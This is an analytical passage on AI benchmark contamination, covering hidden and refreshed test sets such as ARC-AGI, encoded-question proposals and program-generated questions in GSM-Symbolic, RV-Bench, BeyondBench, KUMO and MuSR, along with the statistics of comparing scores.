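Secret items can't enter training data through a public file. ARC-AGI, a test series François Chollet began in 2019, shows how much protection this gives. Each puzzle in the first two versions gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be that all objects fall to the bottom.

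Version 1 has 800 public puzzles and 200 hidden ones. The organisers divide the hidden puzzles into two sets of 100 (*ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). They use the private set to test programs that they can run themselves. They use the semi-private set to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so the organisers have to send the puzzles there. They call this set semi-private because it has left their control and might leak.

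Even the private set gave away some information through its scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, estimate that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles over four competitions. If a team changes its program and its score rises from 34 to 35, it has learned something about the hidden puzzles. After enough trials, a program may do better on those 100 puzzles than on others of the same kind.

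Hiding the puzzles also couldn't stop people from finding solutions by trial and error. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20%, but all the entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible programs. In late 2024, a preview of o3 scored 88% on the semi-private set, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle.

The organisers, now the ARC Prize Foundation, released a harder version 2 in March 2025 and version 3, a set of small games, a year later. The last column below gives results from November 2026.

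| Version | Hidden items (semi-private + private) | Early score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 100 | 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| 2 | 120 + 120 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| 3 | 55 + 55 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard set-up, 100% on an adapted one |

The leading models can no longer be ranked on the first two versions. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries tie at 98.5% on version 1, which suggests that they all fail the same one or two puzzles. On version 2, GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 95.8% to 93.8%, but with only 120 puzzles, that gap is smaller than its standard error. This fits Akhtar and colleagues' finding that hidden tests saturate about as fast as public ones, though their sample included only four hidden tests.

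Leaked puzzles are unlikely to be the main reason for the higher scores. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on version 2's private set in that year's competition. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. The organisers don't send this set to commercial developers, and the winning programs can run offline.

A hidden set is still vulnerable if it closely resembles public material. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions that pass a check. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe that something like this has helped models on versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI. As evidence, they cite Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of digits, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta,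 the colours used in the public ARC-AGI material. Its training evidently covered that material, but this doesn't show that it included any hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the familiarity helped or tell whether it was deliberate.

### ARC-AGI-3

In the third version, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation made the 110 hidden games harder than the 25 public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

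The foundation also tested custom software that helps a model play. With software that researchers had built around three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game but stayed at 0% on a different one. The foundation therefore excludes results that use such software, and all scores on public games, from its official leaderboard.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes:

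$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the number that a fairly efficient human player needed on a first attempt. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. The foundation stops a model at about five times the human number, so any level it completes earns at least about 4%. Later levels count for more than early ones. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, which means that even the best model completed very few levels.

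GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and OpenAI traced much of the difficulty to the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also cut off the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old moves with a summary, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

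ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of set-up. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted one uses the developer's own memory features. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

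The two scores measure different things, and the lower one still leaves room for improvement. But the adapted result shows that the model can master these games when it retains its own reasoning. With that set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The best scores on the test rose from near zero to almost perfect in under six months, even though its hidden games were unlike the public ones.

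### Trusting the owner of a hidden test

Outsiders cannot check a secret test for errors. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and Pro because it could read the items. Ten models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The puzzles they miss may be sound but hard, or may have wrong reference answers, and only the foundation and those it shares the puzzles with can check.

Outsiders also have to trust the owner not to show the items to a favoured developer. The foundation says it gives version 3's private games to a very limited number of partners. Sharing items more widely makes independent checks easier but also makes leaks more likely.

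Testing a commercial model creates a further risk, because the developer's servers receive the questions. They don't receive the reference answers, but a strong model or a paid expert can often supply those. If the test is a game, the record of a winning session contains a solution. The developer may promise not to keep this data, but outsiders usually can't verify that.

The foundation could detect a leak by comparing a model's scores on the semi-private and private sets, but only for models it can run itself. This would work well for version 2, because the foundation matched the sets so closely that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point. The check isn't possible for the closed commercial models that create the risk, because running them on the private set would mean sending out those puzzles too.

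A test's owner could publish hidden questions after replacing them, so that others can at least check them for errors. This requires a steady supply of new questions.

### Questions with a date

Some benchmarks rely on recent questions instead of secret ones. They record when each question was published, and testers use only those published after a model's training cutoff. LiveCodeBench does this with problems from programming contests, and LiveBench, which covers a broader range of subjects, adds new questions over time. New editions of mathematics competitions such as AIME also provide recent questions, and AIME 2025 helped show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on much of MATH-500.

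A public question goes out of date as soon as developers train a model on newer text, so a fair comparison of two models can use only questions published after both models' training cutoffs. Suppose a contest site supplies 40 usable problems a month, and testers compare two models at the end of September. If one model's cutoff is the end of January and the other's is the end of June, the first has 320 new problems and the second has 120. Only the 120 are new to both, and using them alone raises the standard error at a score of 50% from 2.8 points to 4.6.

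The supply is much smaller for competition mathematics. Measuring a score of around 50% with a standard error of 2 points takes 625 items, but AIME provides only 30 a year. Testers would need more than 20 years of competitions, and most of the problems would be old by then.

A recent release date also doesn't guarantee new content. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so knowledge of the original probably helped. A new contest problem may likewise need only a standard method that the model has used thousands of times in training.

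Each time a team refreshes a test, it has to find new questions, check the answers, write the grading tests and run the models again. SWE-bench Verified still had at least 82 seriously flawed items after three engineers had reviewed each candidate, and a team that publishes new questions every month or two has less time for such checks.

New questions also don't keep a test difficult. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the leading models on LiveBench already had nearly equal scores. If the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, better models will still end up answering most of them correctly, even if none leak.

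### Comparing scores from different months

If a new model scores 74% on June's questions and an older one scored 70% on January's, the new model may be better, or June's questions may be easier. The best solution is to run the older model on June's questions too. This costs money each time, and it becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the older model.

Alternatively, testers can estimate the change in difficulty by running a reference model on both sets. With 500 questions in each set and a score of about 70%, that estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points, so it can't settle a 4-point difference. The reference model's training cutoff must also fall before both dates. If its training data included January's questions but not June's, the June set would look harder than it was.

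A benchmark can change gradually by replacing, say, the oldest sixth of its questions each month. The January and February tests then share five sixths of their questions, but the January and July tests share none. Keeping some questions permanently would link distant months, but those questions are the most likely to leak, and if they did, later models would seem better than they are. Refreshing a test therefore makes it somewhat worse at measuring progress over time but better at comparing current models.

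### Releasing questions in encoded form

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, a 2026 position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues object to both hidden and refreshed tests. They argue that hidden tests are hard for others to verify, and that refreshed tests break comparisons over time and soon enter training data anyway. They propose publishing a benchmark in a form that models can answer but can't learn from.

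Their idea uses a difference between answering a question and training on it. As a language model reads a question, each of its layers turns every token into two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. To write an answer, the model needs only these stored numbers and its internal state at the last token. It no longer needs the words. Ordinary training, by contrast, minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

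which measures how badly the model predicts each token *x<sub>t</sub>* from the ones before it. Without the tokens, nobody can calculate this sum. Benchmark owners would therefore publish the stored numbers and the final state in place of each question, along with the reference answer in plain text.

Recovering the original text from the encoded questions would have to be impractical, and models would have to give about the same answers as they would to the plain questions. The encoding would also have to be translatable for other models, because each model has its own internal numbers. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest encoding each benchmark with a few widely used models and calculating a translation to each remaining model from the two models' parameters. Storage seems manageable, since all of MMLU would take about 3.7 gigabytes after compression.

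Al-Lawati and colleagues' claim that the scheme also blocks fine-tuning is less convincing, because the reference answers are public. A developer could keep the stored numbers fixed, feed in the correct answer after them and train the model to make that answer more likely. The model wouldn't learn the question's wording, but its score could still rise.

The first two conditions are also in tension. A model that understands an encoded question well enough to answer it may be able to repeat it when asked, revealing the text. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose adding noise and other protections against recovery, but noise strong enough to prevent repetition might also make the model's answers less accurate.

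Even a secure version would share some drawbacks of a hidden test. Outsiders couldn't read the questions to look for errors, and developers of closed models would have to let testers feed in encoded questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that tests with many turns, such as ARC-AGI-3 or SWE-bench, would need a different method.

### The cost of a new item

The checks on SWE-bench Verified give some idea of the labour involved. Engineers carried out three reviews of each of 1,699 candidates, or 5,097 in total, and at least 828 more in the later audit. If 418 of the 500 items are sound, that is about 14 reviews for every sound item. This doesn't include the work of the programmers who originally reported and fixed the bugs, which was available for free.

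The ARC-AGI foundation reports paying human testers $115 to $150 for each of 515 sessions in its trials for version 2, or between $59,000 and $77,000 before bonuses. The sessions covered 1,848 candidate test grids at about $32 to $42 per grid, including many that the foundation later dropped.

Games cost more to test. The foundation recruited 486 people for version 3 and paid each of them $115 to $140 a session, plus $5 for every game they solved. If each person came only once, the session fees totaled between $56,000 and $68,000. The testers tried 414 candidate games, of which the foundation released 135, so the session fees were between $410 and $500 per released game. The foundation probably spent more on the studio of developers who designed and revised the games and built the software to run them.

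Running the models is expensive too. Running GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with the standard set-up cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, roughly as much as the testers' fees for producing one game. A program that creates test items and computes their answers could remove most of the cost of writing and checking them, but not the cost of running the models.

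## Generating questions from templates and programs

The simplest generators fill in a template, which is a question with blanks for names and numbers. Others build each puzzle from scratch.

### From parameters to a question

A generator first samples parameters, such as the numbers in a word problem or the size of a puzzle. It builds a problem from them and computes the answer with a solver. It then checks that there is only one answer, or lists every valid answer so the grading program can accept any of them. Finally, it writes the problem as text.

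Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned a GSM8K question about a child's toys into a template. A simplified version reads:

> {name} has {x} building blocks, {y} stuffed animals and {z} stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to {total} toys. How many balls are in the tube?

The answer is *total* − (*x* + *y* + *z*). In the template, *x*, *y* and *z* each lie between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200.

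Suppose the program draws the name Maya, the numbers 24, 17 and 39, and a total of 200. The first three numbers add up to 80, so the tube holds 200 − 80 = 120 balls. This is within the allowed range, so the program writes out the question about Maya's toys with 120 as the reference answer. Next it draws Omar, 63, 41, 12 and a total of 213, which gives 213 − 116 = 97 balls. If it then draws 90, 80, 70 and a total of 150, the answer would be −90 balls, so it discards the draw and draws again.

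Puzzles often need a more careful check because they can have more than one solution. In the N-Queens puzzle, the solver places *n* queens on an *n* × *n* chessboard so that none attacks another. A 4 × 4 board has two solutions, and a grading program that accepted only one would reject a correct answer. A Sudoku grid should have one solution, but it can have several if the generator removes too many digits.

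### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made templates from 100 GSM8K test questions and generated 50 instances of each. This gave them 50 sets of 100 questions, each set containing one version of every original. They read ten random instances per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They then tested 25 models.

GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of questions, made by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. A second clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces it to $18. A separate set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause meant not to affect the answer.

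The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

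Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied from set to set, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst differed by about 15 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

### Chance and larger numbers

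ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* objects that scores vary between sets about as much as they would by chance. If a model solves 82% of questions, its scores on independent sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. For Phi-3.5-mini, the figure was 3.4. The best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini.

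Phi-3.5-mini's scores varied across the 50 sets, so it must have solved some templates with certain names and numbers but not with others. If it had either always or never solved a given template, every set would have received the same score. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary this much when only the names changed. A reply in ICLR Blogposts is that people and models both make arithmetic slips, which is different from not knowing what to calculate.

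These figures also show that extra instances of the same templates can add little precision. Phi-3.5-mini's average over all 5,000 instances has a standard error of about 1.9 points as an estimate of its skill at such problems in general. About 400 unrelated questions would give the same precision. Most of the error comes from the choice of 100 templates, and extra instances can't reduce that part.

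The drop from the original questions to the new ones is also less certain than it first appeared. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact. A reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts that allowed for error in those scores found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and that one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged in an appendix that their results are not significant under those assumptions.

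Two of the four significant differences may come from a copying mistake. The original results table lists identical GSM-Symbolic scores for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. It also lists identical GSM-Symbolic scores for the two versions of Llama3-8b.

The reanalysis had to rely on published averages, so it couldn't compare each original question with its own variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and made that comparison. They found a significant change in eight models, compared with about one expected by chance. The effect seems real for some small models of that period, but Mirzadeh and colleagues' broader claim about language models needs more evidence.

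Larger numbers explain part of it. In the toy question, the original total was 62 and the answer was 14, and the template's ranges exclude both. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their logarithms:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

The original toy question, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, has a *γ* of 5.1, while the versions about Maya and Omar have 6.5 and 6.8. Across the benchmark, the generated questions also tended to have larger numbers. After the researchers adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When the models wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic, the size of the numbers no longer affected their results.

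### Clauses that may or may not matter

The drop on GSM-NoOp is much too large to be chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8b both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* offers a different explanation: a reader may reasonably assume that a question mentions the small kiwis because they matter. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to add a supposedly irrelevant clause to each of 945 questions. Before the clauses were checked for relevance, they lowered scores about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus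 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

In one clause that failed the check, a review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which could change his total. In a clause that passed, a worker had taken three unpaid days off in February, but the question was about a later month.

The result is good evidence that ambiguous wording caused much of the drop in this new set, but weaker evidence about Apple's questions. A second auditing model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous clauses is unclear, although the drop disappeared under either audit. A language model may also tend to approve clauses that other language models easily ignore. With 117 questions, a real drop of a few points could go undetected.

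Some of the original failures were also real mistakes. One question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

The evidence suggests that current models are much more stable than those of 2024. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, in increasing strength, to the same 100 problems and finds that the stronger models mostly handle changes of format and wording. GPT-4o and o1-preview had already scored above 92% on the basic GSM-Symbolic set in 2024, so that set leaves little room to rank their successors.

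### RV-Bench

*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to harder mathematics. Its benchmark, RV-Bench, uses 230 short programs. Half are based on competition problems from MATH, and half on exercises from the coding site LeetCode that the researchers rewrote as mathematics questions. Each program picks random numbers, computes the answer and writes out the question. Running each program five times produced 1,150 questions. The researchers adjusted the programs by hand to keep the new versions about as hard as the originals.

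All 33 models scored about 4 to 18 points lower on the new versions. On the MATH half, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 97.4% to 92.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to 92.5%. Contamination could explain these drops, since MATH is a popular public test. But o3-mini also lost 5 points on the LeetCode exercises, which Hong and colleagues chose because models were unlikely to have seen them as mathematics questions. Either the models remembered LeetCode's own examples, or some of the new versions were harder despite the adjustments.

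The drops may have another explanation, because a few programs account for most of them. For seven of the 115 MATH programs, o3-mini solved the original problem but at most one of the five new versions. Those seven programs account for at least 28 of its 43 wrong answers on the new versions, enough to explain its entire drop. DeepSeek-R1 also failed this way on seven programs, which account for 28 to 35 of its 43 wrong answers and most of its drop.

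A model might fail in this way because it memorised the original answer. The same pattern could also appear if the program computed the wrong answer, or if the grading rule rejected a correct answer for its format. RV-Bench requires an exact match, so it could make the second kind of error. If several unrelated models fail on the same seven programs, a fault in the programs is the more likely explanation.

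### BeyondBench

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates puzzles and calculations without starting from existing questions. Its 44 tasks are grouped by difficulty. The 29 easy tasks include sorting, counting and arithmetic on lists of numbers. The five medium tasks, which have 49 variations, ask the model to continue number sequences. The ten hard tasks, which have 68 variations, include Sudoku, N-Queens and Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

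For arithmetic, the program computes the answer directly. For puzzles such as Sudoku, it uses constraint solvers, which search for every arrangement that satisfies the rules. The program skips puzzles that have no solution, and if a puzzle has several, the grading program accepts any of them.

Each task has parameters that set its difficulty. A list can have 8 to 64 numbers, a Sudoku grid 30 to 50 empty cells, and a Tower of Hanoi 3 to 12 disks. The Tower of Hanoi quickly becomes demanding because the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Srivastava and colleagues allow about 12 tokens per move, so eight disks need 255 moves and 3,060 tokens, while ten need 1,023 moves and 12,276 tokens.

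BeyondBench shrinks any problem whose expected answer would take up more than 85% of the model's output limit, because a model that runs out of space would fail even if it could otherwise solve the puzzle. This is fairer to each model, but it could make comparisons between models less fair if those with lower limits received easier problems. Srivastava and colleagues state that every model received identical problems in their main runs, which would avoid this.

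They tested 101 models, the newest from 2025. On the hard tasks, GPT-5 scored 71.7% with tools such as a calculator and code execution, but 50.3% without them. Tools raised the score of the much smaller GPT-5-nano from 22.3% to 69.8%. With tools, a model can write a Sudoku solver instead of working through the grid itself, so the two settings test rather different skills. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored highest on the hard tasks, at 59.4%.

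Scores often fell sharply as the puzzles grew. Models that solved 80 to 90% of 4 × 4 Sudokus solved fewer than 10% of 9 × 9 ones, and most open models solved Tower of Hanoi with up to five disks but failed with six or more. Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't keep track of a long procedure or backtrack reliably.

Small errors adding up can be expected to cause part of such a fall. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would finish a five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, a six-disk puzzle in 53% and an eight-disk puzzle in only 8%. A steep decline can therefore occur without any sudden loss of ability, although this doesn't explain complete failure at six disks.

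A larger puzzle isn't always harder. In cryptarithmetic, where the solver replaces letters with digits so that a sum works out, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues. Even when changing a parameter makes the task harder, the harder questions may not test more of the same skill.

Srivastava and colleagues also point out that models with scores above 90% on static tests such as GSM8K get only about 50% on BeyondBench, and they conclude that the older scores were inflated. This comparison is weak evidence because Tower of Hanoi and grade-school word problems require different skills. A model could do much worse on Tower of Hanoi even if it had never seen leaked answers to the word problems.

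### KUMO

BeyondBench's puzzles come in a few standard forms. *Generative evaluation of complex reasoning in large language models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KUMO, which instead gives the same kind of logical problem many different settings. In a medical game, for instance, the player receives a list of possible diseases, only one of which is correct, a list of tests, and a guidebook that explains which results rule out which diseases. The player orders tests one at a time, sees each result, and tries to name the disease after as few tests as possible.

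OpenAI's o1 model generated the settings and their contents. Each of the 100 settings has about 50 possible answers and 30 actions. For every game, a program draws a small set of candidates and picks one as the correct answer. A solver then chooses actions and results that together rule out every candidate except the correct one. GPT-4o turns these facts into a guidebook and is then prompted to find and fix errors.

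The solver guarantees that the underlying game has an answer, but not that the guidebook describes the game correctly. In Lin and colleagues' tests, models did better with revised guidebooks than with unrevised ones, which suggests that flaws in the original guidebooks caused some of the models' mistakes. The risk of an incorrect description is greater when a generator has a language model write a whole story.

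An easy game has four candidates and six actions, and a hard one has 12 candidates and 16 actions. The researchers tested 23 models from 2025 or earlier and compared them with university students in five settings. Many models beat the students on easy games. On hard games, only the three reasoning models, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, did about as well as the students.

Besides the share of correct answers, KUMO measures wasted effort:

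$$\text{relative action count} = \frac{\text{actions taken} - \text{fewest needed}}{\text{fewest needed}}$$

A search program calculates how many actions a perfect player would need on average. If that number is 4 and the model takes 6, its relative action count is 0.5. This measure can distinguish between models that all find the right answer. On easy games across all 100 settings, for example, DeepSeek-V3 was correct slightly more often than DeepSeek-R1 (86% against 83%), but the reasoning models generally needed fewer actions.

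Lin and colleagues conclude from the games' novelty that models can genuinely reason. The games probably were new, and their varied settings make simple recall unlikely. But ruling out candidates one by one is a familiar method, and a model can apply it to a new list of diseases without having to invent a method of its own.

### Counting questions and counting methods

The main argument that generated questions resist contamination is that there are too many of them to memorise. Suppose a generator can produce *N* different instances, all equally likely. If a model saw *m* of them in training and the test contains *n*, the expected number of exact repeats is

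$$\frac{n \times m}{N} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 10^{9}}{10^{15}} = 0.001$$

for a test of 1,000 questions, a billion instances seen in training and 10<sup>15</sup> possible instances. Even one exact repeat would be very unlikely. Srivastava and colleagues make a similar argument for BeyondBench, but with up to 10<sup>12</sup> instances in the training data. Their bound of 0.001 is the chance that any single question repeats, so a test of 1,000 could contain one repeat on average.

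The calculation depends on counting the instances correctly. BeyondBench's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> counts combinations of parameters and random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws), but two seeds can produce the same puzzle. N-Queens with board sizes from 4 to 12 and no other conditions has only nine different puzzles, however many seeds there are. Requiring some queens to be on particular squares creates more. For N-Queens and one other task, the paper gives only "over 10<sup>12</sup>". If the true number were close to that, the expected number of repeats in the example above would be about 1 instead of 0.001.

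The test must also be a fresh random draw. BeyondBench's main results all used the same published seed, 42, and the software is public, so anyone can reproduce the questions and train on them. Using a new seed after each model's training cutoff would prevent this.

More fundamentally, the calculation counts questions and ignores how people or models solve them. If the 10<sup>15</sup> instances come from 100 templates with 10<sup>13</sup> fillings each, there may be only 100 methods to learn. A model that saw a billion random instances would see about ten million from each template. Even 1,000 random instances would almost certainly include all 100 templates, since the expected number left out is 100 × 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.004.

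The toy template alone allows about 100 million combinations of numbers, but anyone who has learned to add three of them and subtract the sum from the fourth can solve every one. Srivastava and colleagues accept that models may learn such methods and regard this as real algorithmic learning, which their benchmark is meant to measure. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model can carry out known procedures. But varying the numbers does not protect a test of how a model handles unfamiliar problems, because a model trained on the generator's output will have practised every type of question in it.

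### Faults that repeat

A mistake in a template affects every question generated from it, whereas a mistake in a human-written question affects only that question. If one of GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates gives the wrong answer, 50 of the 5,000 reference answers are wrong. Models that answer those 50 questions correctly are marked wrong, which can look like a consistent weakness in reasoning.

Ambiguous wording is hard for a program to detect because the solver uses only the numbers, not the text. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of answering GSM-Symbolic questions and finds that some questions fail identically with all three. It says these questions may be ambiguous and suggests testing them on people. Testing one or two instances of each template this way would take far less work than checking every question.

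Random parameters can also make problems trivial or impossible. One BeyondBench task, Boolean satisfiability, requires setting each variable to true or false so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", is true. Puzzles have 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses. Suppose each clause has three variables and the program draws clauses at random. With 3 variables and 20 clauses, about 53% of the puzzles have no solution. With 8 variables and 5 clauses, a random guess is right about half the time. BeyondBench's solver detects the impossible puzzles, but the easily guessed ones would pass its check.

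KUMO has a similar problem with games that are too easy. A perfect player needs three to five actions to finish most easy games. For hard games, the most common number is two, although the average is 6.7. The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to a particular game's difficulty. A generator could instead sort games by the number of actions they require, which the search program already calculates.

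A generator's rules can also reveal the answer. KUMO's solver ensures that, for each wrong candidate, some available action will rule it out, but it doesn't require any action that could have ruled out the correct one. If the guidebook lists no test that could exclude a particular disease, a player who knows this rule can name that disease at once. Lin and colleagues' search program uses this shortcut when it calculates the fewest actions needed. A doctor could not diagnose a patient this way, because the lack of a test that could exclude a disease isn't evidence that the patient has it.

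## Generating stories around a hidden chain of reasoning

A program that can check a formal puzzle can often solve it too, and BeyondBench's results with tools suggest that many models can write such a program. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *MuSR* that rule-based programs could also solve several earlier tests of reasoning in language. Tests of common sense are harder to solve this way, but most need only one or two steps of reasoning. MuSR, short for "multistep soft reasoning", is meant to combine long reasoning with common sense. A program sets the answer, and GPT-4 spreads the evidence for it through a story.

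### The murder of Mack

In one MuSR mystery, someone kills Mack with nunchaku at a bungee-jumping site, and the suspects are Mackenzie and Ana.

The generator starts with the solution. It picks a murderer at random and creates a set of hidden facts, *F*, with three facts about each suspect. The murderer, here Mackenzie, has a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets two of these, plus a suspicious detail with no bearing on the crime. Ana has a motive and an opportunity, and she keeps her car obsessively clean. A short program, Φ, derives the answer from the hidden facts:

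$$\Phi(F) = \text{the suspect } x \text{ for whom } F \text{ contains means}(x),\ \text{motive}(x)\ \text{and opportunity}(x)$$

GPT-4 then builds a tree of supporting facts under each of the six hidden facts. For every statement, it supplies two facts about the case and one piece of common sense that together imply the statement. It then does the same for each of the two new facts. The tree for Mackenzie's means looks roughly like this:

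- Mackenzie has a means.
    - He owns nunchaku.
        - People saw him buy nunchaku.
        - Nunchaku turned up in his house.
        - *Common sense:* someone who buys a weapon and has the same weapon at home owns it.
    - He is skilled with nunchaku.
        - He practises martial arts, including nunchaku.
        - Martial arts training covers nunchaku techniques.
        - *Common sense:* people who practise with a weapon can become skilled with it.
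    - *Common sense:* someone who owns nunchaku and handles them well could use them in a crime.

The story includes only the case facts at the bottom of each tree, four for each hidden fact and 24 in all. Readers have to supply the common sense. Reasoning from these facts up to Mackenzie's guilt takes ten deductions and nine pieces of common sense.

Small programs called validators check each new branch for shortcuts, often by searching for forbidden words. They ban the word "motive" lower in the tree, for instance, so readers have to infer Mackenzie's motive from his jealousy of Mack. If GPT-4 can't produce a valid branch after three retries, the generator cuts the branch and uses the statement above it as a clue.

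Finally, GPT-4 writes the story in chapters, one for each suspect. For each chapter, it receives only that suspect's clues, because it tended to drop facts when it had to fit all of them into one story. The combined story is about 900 words long.

In the finished story, a detective learns that Ana travelled to the site with Mack and that Mack had ridiculed her religion. Mackenzie bought nunchaku a week before the murder, lost the team captaincy to Mack and admits he was at the site. Nothing connects Ana with the weapon, so the answer is Mackenzie.

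The story also has faults that the checks missed. One clue to Ana's opportunity is that, according to records, nobody else was at the site that day, yet other clues place Mackenzie there. GPT-4 also added dust to Mackenzie's nunchaku. The dust isn't in either suspect's tree, and it suggests he hadn't used them lately. As with KUMO's guidebooks, the text can fail to match the solution behind it.

### Object placement and team allocation

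MuSR has 756 items: 250 murder mysteries, 256 object placements and 250 team allocations. In object placement, people move things around, and the question is where a particular person would look for an item. The answer is the last place that person saw it go, or its original place if they saw no move. Each bystander has a 33% chance of seeing a move, and the tree includes a reason why they did or didn't. For example, a barista may have missed a move while busy decorating a coffee.

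Team allocation asks for the best way to divide three people between two jobs. Each person has a hidden skill of 0, 1 or 2 at each job, and each pair has a hidden teamwork score. The program scores every arrangement as

$$\text{score} = \text{each person's skill at their job} + \text{teamwork of the pair who share a job}$$

Suppose Lee scores 2 for cooking and 0 for serving, Kim scores 0 and 2, and Sam scores 1 and 2. The teamwork score is 2 for Kim and Sam, 1 for Lee and Sam, and 0 for Lee and Kim. If Lee cooks while the others serve, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 for skill plus 2 for teamwork, or 8. The next best arrangement, in which Kim serves while the others cook, gives 2 + 2 + 1 for skill plus 1 for teamwork, or 6. The generator would accept this item because it requires the best arrangement to lead by at least 2. The story then replaces the numbers with remarks about people's experience,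 preferences and relationships.

### Can people solve the stories?

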